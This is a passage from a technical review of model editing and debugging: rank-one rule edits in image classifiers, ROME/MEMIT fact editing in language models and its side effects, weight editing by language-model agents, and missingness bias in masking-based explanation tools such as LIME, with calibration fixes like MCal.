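where N_pre and N_post are the numbers of repainted images it misclassifies before and after the edit. If repainting causes 40 errors and 30 remain, the score is 25%. If the edit raises the number to 50, the score is −25%. Damage to ordinary photos does not enter this formula, so the group separately excluded any setting that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25 percentage points.

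Editing and fine-tuning both corrected many errors in the class that supplied the exemplars. With only three exemplars, editing also reduced errors in other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points, and the gains extended to textures absent from the exemplars. Fine-tuning, however, usually caused more errors in the other classes than it fixed, and more examples often made this worse. A plausible reason is that all the examples had the same label. A network can fit such examples by raising that class's score whenever the altered concept appears, much as CLIP came to associate "iPod" with "teapot".

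The claim that editing needs almost no new data requires some qualification, because the group chose the layer and training settings for each combination of concept and style by looking at 30% of the repainted images, including images from other classes. Someone with only one exemplar could not do this. The group chose the settings for fine-tuning the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the benchmark probably shows editing at its best. For the snow and "iPod" tests, the group reused settings that had worked well on the synthetic images, which is closer to how someone would use the method in practice.

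In practice, an edit also involves more than one key and one value. Constraining the layer over the whole image worked better than constraining it only where the altered concept appeared, which Bau and colleagues had done and the group had expected to do. The group also used the whole image in the snow and "iPod" tests. They suggest that the unchanged regions help to preserve the layer's other associations. Edits without the rank-one restriction corrected far fewer errors, probably because they fitted the few exemplars too closely. Editing later layers also gave better results.

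The repainted images are useful for debugging even without an edit, because they are counterfactuals. Repainting the grass lowered VGG16's accuracy on croquet balls by 25% but did not change its accuracy on collies. Predictions of "groom" depended on a dress being present, and predictions of "tench", a fish, depended on a person being present. These results can suggest which rule to edit, though style transfer also leaves artifacts that may affect a classifier's predictions.

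People still have to judge whether a rule should be changed. Santurkar and colleagues manually removed the benchmark cases in which the repainted concept was essential to the class, such as the coat that distinguishes a terrier from a poodle. They also warn that direct editing could make it easier to plant a vulnerability, for example by changing how a model treats one demographic group.

### Editing facts in language models

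Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the same equation to change facts in language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find which layers matter when a model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", they added noise to the subject's name, which usually made the model answer wrongly. They then restored the model's internal values one at a time to see which ones brought back the correct answer. The strongest early effects came from middle layers at the last token of the name (a token is a word or part of one).

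Their method, ROME, edits one of these layers. The key is the layer's input at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over several texts placed before it. Gradient descent finds the value, an output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the subject. The edited part of the layer is linear, so the formula for Λ applies exactly. In 10,000 tests on GPT-2 XL, an early language model, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

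Later studies report weaker results, especially after many edits. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) had edited models write full answers and averaged four scores: giving the new answer, handling paraphrases, leaving unrelated answers alone, and reasoning with the new fact. On a reasoning model with eight billion weights, ROME averaged 24.75 out of 100 for single edits and 0.25 after a sequence of edits. A baseline that stored the new facts as text and retrieved them when needed scored 56.59 and 60.19, but the model answered more slowly.

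Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to how unevenly a model's internal values vary. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction is more than 100 million times as strong as the weakest. An edit that spills even slightly into a weak direction can cause a change larger than all the normal variation there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, instead locate the problem in the strongest directions of the weight matrices, which they link to the model's general abilities. Protecting those directions preserved much of the models' general ability in tests with up to 20,000 edits. This supports their account but does not rule out damage in the weak directions. Ren and colleagues describe their theory as a hypothesis and do not reject weight editing altogether.

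How many edits a model can take without serious damage depends on the method and the model. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), AlphaEdit, a newer method with constraints meant to protect unrelated knowledge, preserved most general abilities after 100 medical edits. In the same tests, MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads facts over several layers, made some models produce nonsense. But according to *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), both methods substantially damaged models when they changed thousands of facts at once.

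The usual tests of edits can miss such damage entirely. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with each of several methods. In three of five combinations of model and method, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to chance, while the edits still scored 100%. One of the three was AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B.

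MEMIT did better on that model, with MMLU accuracy falling only from 62.75% to 60.50%. But Anand also asked about unedited facts, giving the model a correct, an outdated and a misleading document with each question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%. Real searches rarely return such contradictory documents, so the drop may differ in ordinary use. MEMIT had changed five layers, but applying the change to any one of them alone had almost no effect on how the model weighed evidence, so checking the layers one by one would have missed the problem.

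These results do not transfer directly to image classifiers, but they show gaps in the 2021 benchmark. Santurkar and colleagues judged side effects mainly by overall accuracy. They also evaluated each edit separately and did not test whether a classifier still works after hundreds of successive edits.

### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, make an even smaller change than a rank-one edit. A hair-colour classifier, for example, may associate men with non-blond hair. They treat the spurious feature, in this case being male, as a class of its own and train a new final layer on a copy of the network to recognise it. They then score the connections by how strongly and how exclusively they contribute to the new class, and replace the weight of the highest-scoring connection with a calculated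 value.

They report results that match or beat those of methods that require retraining. The user can also choose how much to suppress the feature, which is useful because a spurious correlation is not always harmful. For example, sea in the background is reasonable evidence that a bird is a gull, as long as the classifier can still recognise a gull on land.

### Language-model agents as editors

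In 2026 researchers began to let language models decide which weights to change. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, gave five language models tools for inspecting and editing image classifiers, but no access to gradients or the images. Typical requests were to move one bird species to another class or to stop the classifier confusing two classes. The language models received five or eight examples of what to change and 64 of what to leave alone, and could make at most eight edits. The score was the share of target images corrected minus the share of other images spoiled.

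On networks with standard training, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.63 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.60. Both almost always edited the final layer. Astra did so in 291 of 292 cases and Opus in 296 of 308. Opus's changes were nearly always rank-one and typically involved 2 to 8% of the features. Opus raised the weights of those features for the desired class and lowered them for the current one.

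This edit is narrower than the 2021 edit. Santurkar and colleagues changed layers before the final one, so their edits could help every class in which a concept appeared. An agent that changes the final-layer weights of two classes leaves all other class scores unchanged. The agents' edits also lowered overall accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, far more than the 0.25 points allowed in the 2021 benchmark.

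Ropinski and Kranz also asked whether different training makes a network easier to edit. Their own method, which simulates edits during training, raised the averages to 0.74 for Astra and 0.72 for Opus. They also considered Wong and colleagues' sparse final layer, which improved the score by 0.13 over standard training in a preliminary screening with six editing scripts. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less confident, gained 0.19, and two methods that rehearse edits gained 0.22 and 0.24. They therefore did not test the sparse layer with agents, so its effect on agents' edits is unknown. The screening may have favoured Ropinski and Kranz's method, since two of the six scripts used the editing rules it rehearses.

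In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026), Li, Cai and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 a harder task, because in most rounds it was not told whether anything was wrong. They planted faults that can arise when someone moves a vision model to a new system, such as reversed colour channels or weights stored in the wrong order. The agent could read the weights and run the model up to 50 times. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least 80% of the lost performance.

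The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 sound ones. With only 21 sound cases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 13%. When the agent correctly identified the fault and its location, it repaired the model in 115 of 124 cases, so diagnosis was the main difficulty.

Li and colleagues tested whether the diagnosis needed an agent by writing a script, after seeing the faults and the agent's solutions. The script repaired 30 of 48 models with the kinds of fault it was written for, and the agent repaired 33. The script repaired 4 of 15 models with five new kinds of fault, and the agent repaired all 15. Li and colleagues chose the new faults because the script did not cover them, and they acknowledge that five more checks would cover them. The agent's advantage is that nobody has to list the possible faults in advance.

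All the planted faults had a known exact or nearly exact inverse, because a correct version of the model already existed. When a model learns a spurious correlation in training, there is no earlier correct version to restore, so these results are weak evidence of how well an agent would repair that kind of fault.

The agent also needed a record of the model's normal internal values. Many image networks store averages from training that serve this purpose, but the vision transformer in the study did not, and the object detector's stored averages did not match its behaviour. All 12 faults the agent overlooked were in these two models. When Li and colleagues supplied the missing statistics for the vision transformer, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulty versions and overlooked none, compared with 4 repaired and 4 overlooked without them.

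## How masking parts of an image misleads debugging tools (2022)

Editing a faulty rule requires finding it first, often by removing part of the input and checking whether the prediction changes. For a photo of a dog in its owner's arms, this could mean removing the owner to see whether the classifier still recognises the dog. 3DB could leave the owner out of a rendered scene, but in a photo something has to fill the gap. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed that the filling can itself change the prediction, which makes debugging tools that rely on removal unreliable. They call this distortion missingness bias.

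### How LIME scores the parts of an image

LIME, which Wong and colleagues used to display deep features, is one such tool. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain single predictions of any classifier without looking inside it. LIME first divides the photo into regions of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies, greys out a random selection of regions in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. Finally, it fits a linear model to the results:

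score ≈ a + v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_n z_n.

Here zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the fitted weight vᵢ is the region's importance. Copies that resemble the original photo count for more in the fit. The 2016 version keeps only a few regions so that people can read the result. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 copies per photo and a linear fit with a squared penalty on the weights.

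An example shows how missingness bias can distort these weights. Suppose a photo has two regions, a dog's head and some grass. The head adds 4 to the score for "dog" and the grass adds 1, so the score is 5 with both regions, 4 with the head alone, 1 with the grass alone and 0 with neither. An ordinary linear fit correctly gives weights of 4 and 1. Now suppose any grey area lowers the score by 3, whatever it covers. The four scores become 5, 1, −2 and −3, and the fitted weights become 5.5 and 2.5. The grass now seems to matter almost half as much as the head, although the classifier's use of it has not changed.

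### Why a convolutional network needs every pixel

The ResNets in the earlier sections are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a grid of pixels. A filter multiplies each pixel in its window by a weight and adds up the results. It needs a number at every position, and no number can mark a pixel as missing. For example, a filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 detects vertical edges. On three grey pixels of brightness 0.5, it gives 0 because there is no edge. Blacking out the third pixel changes the result to −0.5, so the network receives evidence of an edge that was not in the photo.

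A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photo into 196 square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers can combine information from any number of tokens, so removing a patch doesn't require a fill colour. One can drop the patch's token and run the network on the rest.

### Crossword puzzles and mazes

Jain and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet validation photos. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping the tokens for the ViT.

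Blacking out half of each photo at random shifted the ResNet's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These labels fit the pattern of black squares better than they fit the rest of the photo. The ViT's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes.

Removing the dog from a dog photo should change the label, so a changed prediction is not always a fault. The team therefore also removed patches in order of importance, which they estimated from a map of how sensitive a ResNet-50's output was to each pixel. The ResNet's predictions changed rapidly even when the team removed the least important patches first, while the ViT usually kept its original prediction with large parts of the photo missing. They also measured how closely each new label was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once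 a quarter of the photo was black, the ResNet's new labels were largely unrelated to the original, while the ViT's were still related.

The bias also appeared with other fill colours, patch sizes and convolutional networks. Blurring the patches instead of blacking them out reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still reveals some of what it is supposed to hide.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found further evidence that the masking pattern itself matters. Blacking out random patches reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy more than blacking out the most important ones first. If lost information were to blame, removing the important patches should have reduced accuracy more. The pattern could explain the result, because important patches tend to lie together, while scattered black squares look like a maze.

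### What this does to explanations

If a fill colour were neutral, LIME's explanations would not depend on it. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations from two colours agreed barely more than two random selections of patches would. When the ViT's tokens for masked patches are dropped, there is nothing to fill, so its explanations cannot vary with the colour and their consistency does not show that they are correct.

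The team checked the correctness of explanations with the top-K ablation test, which removes the K patches that an explanation ranks highest and records whether the prediction changes. With a good explanation, the prediction should change after fewer removals than with a poor one. They compared four explanations for each network: one from the network itself, one from a network of the same design trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking.

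On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the ViT, its own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by its twin's, while the ResNet's explanation and the random ranking had little effect.

The ResNet's result may occur because LIME's rankings are poor, or because the test also blacks out patches, which may change the prediction so readily that even a good ranking has no advantage. Jain and colleagues favour the second explanation for this test. The rankings' dependence on colour is better evidence against them, since two rankings that disagree can't both be right.

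### Retraining or dropping tokens

One remedy is to train the network on masked images so that they become familiar. Sara Hooker and colleagues had proposed retraining networks on images with missing pixels, and Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half of the patches removed. Masking then changed its predictions much less readily, and its own explanation now did best in the top-K test.

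Training a ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics cards. The more serious drawback is that retraining produces a different network, so an explanation of its predictions may not apply to the network that someone set out to debug. Wong and colleagues' sparse layers had the same problem.

Dropping tokens avoids this because the weights stay the same, and retraining barely changed how often the ViT's predictions flipped. But it doesn't help someone who has to debug an existing convolutional network. It can also remove only whole patches, so if a region covers part of a patch, the entire patch must be removed. Tools that fade regions in and out gradually can't use it.

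The comparison between the ResNet and the ViT also changes both the architecture and the method of removal. An additional experiment separates their effects by blacking out the ViT's patches instead of dropping their tokens. The ViT still showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. Some of the benefit therefore comes from using a ViT, even without dropping tokens.

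Later work found limits to token dropping. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) made the attention layers ignore the removed patches, which has the same effect as dropping them, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from those for the full image. The changes were small when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but grew as more were removed. Fine-tuning on masked images reduced the changes considerably, and after that, filling the patches with zeros worked about as well as ignoring them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still describes token dropping as free of missingness bias.

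This conflicts with the 2022 finding that ViTs need no retraining, though the two teams measured different things. Jain and colleagues counted changes in the top label, but probabilities can shift a lot without changing the top label. The more sensitive measure is the relevant one for LIME because LIME fits the scores.

### Giving a convolutional network a hole

Balasubramanian and Feizi found a way to approximate token dropping in a convolutional network without retraining it. Their method, layer masking, passes a record of the hidden positions through the network alongside the image. Before applying each filter, it extends the visible area slightly into the hidden area by averaging neighbouring values, to avoid a sharp edge. It then zeroes any output that depends only on hidden positions.

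A ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photos correctly with half of the patches removed at random. LIME's rankings also improved, since removing the 20 highest-ranked patches lowered accuracy to 33%, compared with 70% for rankings made with black patches and 61% for those made with grey ones.

They also give a reason to doubt that retraining is enough. If someone blacks out a pair of sunglasses exactly along its outline, the black shape still looks like sunglasses. A network trained on images with grey patches generally handled missing areas well, but for some classes it still seemed to use the shape of the mask. Layer masking reduced this effect.

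### Correcting the outputs instead

In March 2026 a co-author of the 2022 paper, Eric Wong, challenged the idea that the bias calls for a new architecture or retraining. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that it is often superficial enough to correct in the network's final scores. They measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

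bias = Σ_c p_c · ln(p_c / q_c),

where p_c is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share for the same inputs unmasked. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. If a model labels half of the full scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 90% of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is

0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

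Their method, MCal, replaces the model's list of class scores z with Wz + b. With m classes, W has m² entries and b has m, so a brain-scan classifier with four classes needs only 20 numbers. To find them, MCal runs the model on pairs of full and masked inputs and adjusts W and b until the corrected scores for the masked input best predict the model's own label for the full one. It measures the error with cross-entropy, as in the sparse layer.

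Fitting the map is a convex problem, so any local minimum of the error is also its lowest value overall. For an input whose full version has label y, the error is ln(Σ_c e^(s_c)) − s_y, where s = Wz + b is the vector of scores. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex in s. Because the model is frozen, z is fixed and s depends linearly on W and b, so the error is also convex in W and b. In one experiment, every fit took at most five seconds.

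The team tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, Llama 3.1 8B for exam questions and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for tables of patient data. To mask the inputs, they blacked out image patches and replaced words with a placeholder and table entries with averages. The results table gives the bias in nats, where lower is better, averaged over different amounts of masking.

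| Dataset | No correction | Other fill | Retraining | Built-in masking | Platt scaling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.127 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.202 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (tissue images) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.166 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.095 | 0.0009 |
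| MedMCQA (questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.113 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.108 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.092 | 0.0034 |

For images, the "built-in masking" baseline is the 2022 remedy, which makes the attention layers ignore the removed patches. It barely helped on two of the image datasets and did slightly worse than black patches on the third. MCal beat built-in masking on all eight datasets and beat retraining on all but the brain scans. Platt scaling, an older correction that rescales and shifts each class score separately, did much worse than MCal. The team also tried temperature scaling, which can't reduce this measure of bias because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which class scores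 highest.

### How much the correction proves

The table's comparison with retraining favours MCal in one respect, because MCal used a separate map for each amount of masking, up to 16 maps for images, while a single retrained model had to handle every amount. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that a single MCal map usually does worse than retraining.

A low score on this measure is also partly built into MCal. At the best fit, the derivative of the error with respect to each entry of b is zero, so the average corrected probability of each class equals that class's share of the labels for full inputs. The measure compares nearly the same quantities, but it counts top labels instead of averaging probabilities. A low score doesn't mean that individual predictions are right. If masking turned ten "healthy" labels into "tumour" and ten "tumour" labels into "healthy", the measured bias would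 be zero.

The ideal bias is also sometimes above zero. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour and the masking hides everything useful. The best guess is then "tumour" every time, which gives a bias of ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 nats without any fault in the model. Some of the bias reported in the table for token dropping may be of this kind, especially since the tests hid up to 15 of every 16 patches.

More direct evidence comes from tests of LIME and a similar tool, SHAP, on the brain scans. With MCal, the top-ranked patches alone preserved more of the model's confidence in its original prediction. But MCal is fitted to restore that prediction on masked images, so confidence could rise even if the rankings were no better. A comparison with a random ranking, which Jain and colleagues included, would show how much of the gain comes from the rankings.

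MCal needs only the model's class scores, so it can work with a model whose weights are private if those scores are available. However, the resulting explanation is of the corrected model, not the original. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, warn that arbitrary corrections may distort the behaviour being explained. Their method, ReCalX, uses temperature scaling with a different temperature for each level of masking. This makes the model's confidence more reliable but never changes the order of the classes, so a masked dog that the model labels "crossword puzzle" keeps that label.

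MCal's ability to change the label makes it useful but also prompts the objection. That objection is weaker if the corrected model agrees with the original on full images, where Sridhar and colleagues report comparable accuracy. Retraining changes far more of the model than MCal does. Token dropping is still better for explaining a ViT with its weights and outputs unchanged, as long as only a modest part of the image is missing. MCal is more practical for a model that cannot be retrained or opened.

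It is less clear how well MCal would work on the original problem of crossword puzzles and mazes. The medical image tests involve few classes, whereas a full map for ImageNet would have 1,001,000 parameters and could easily overfit. Sridhar and colleagues suggest restricting W to its diagonal in such cases, which would leave 2,000 parameters. But a linear map can recover only information that is still in the scores, and nobody has shown that a ResNet's scores for a half-black photo contain enough.
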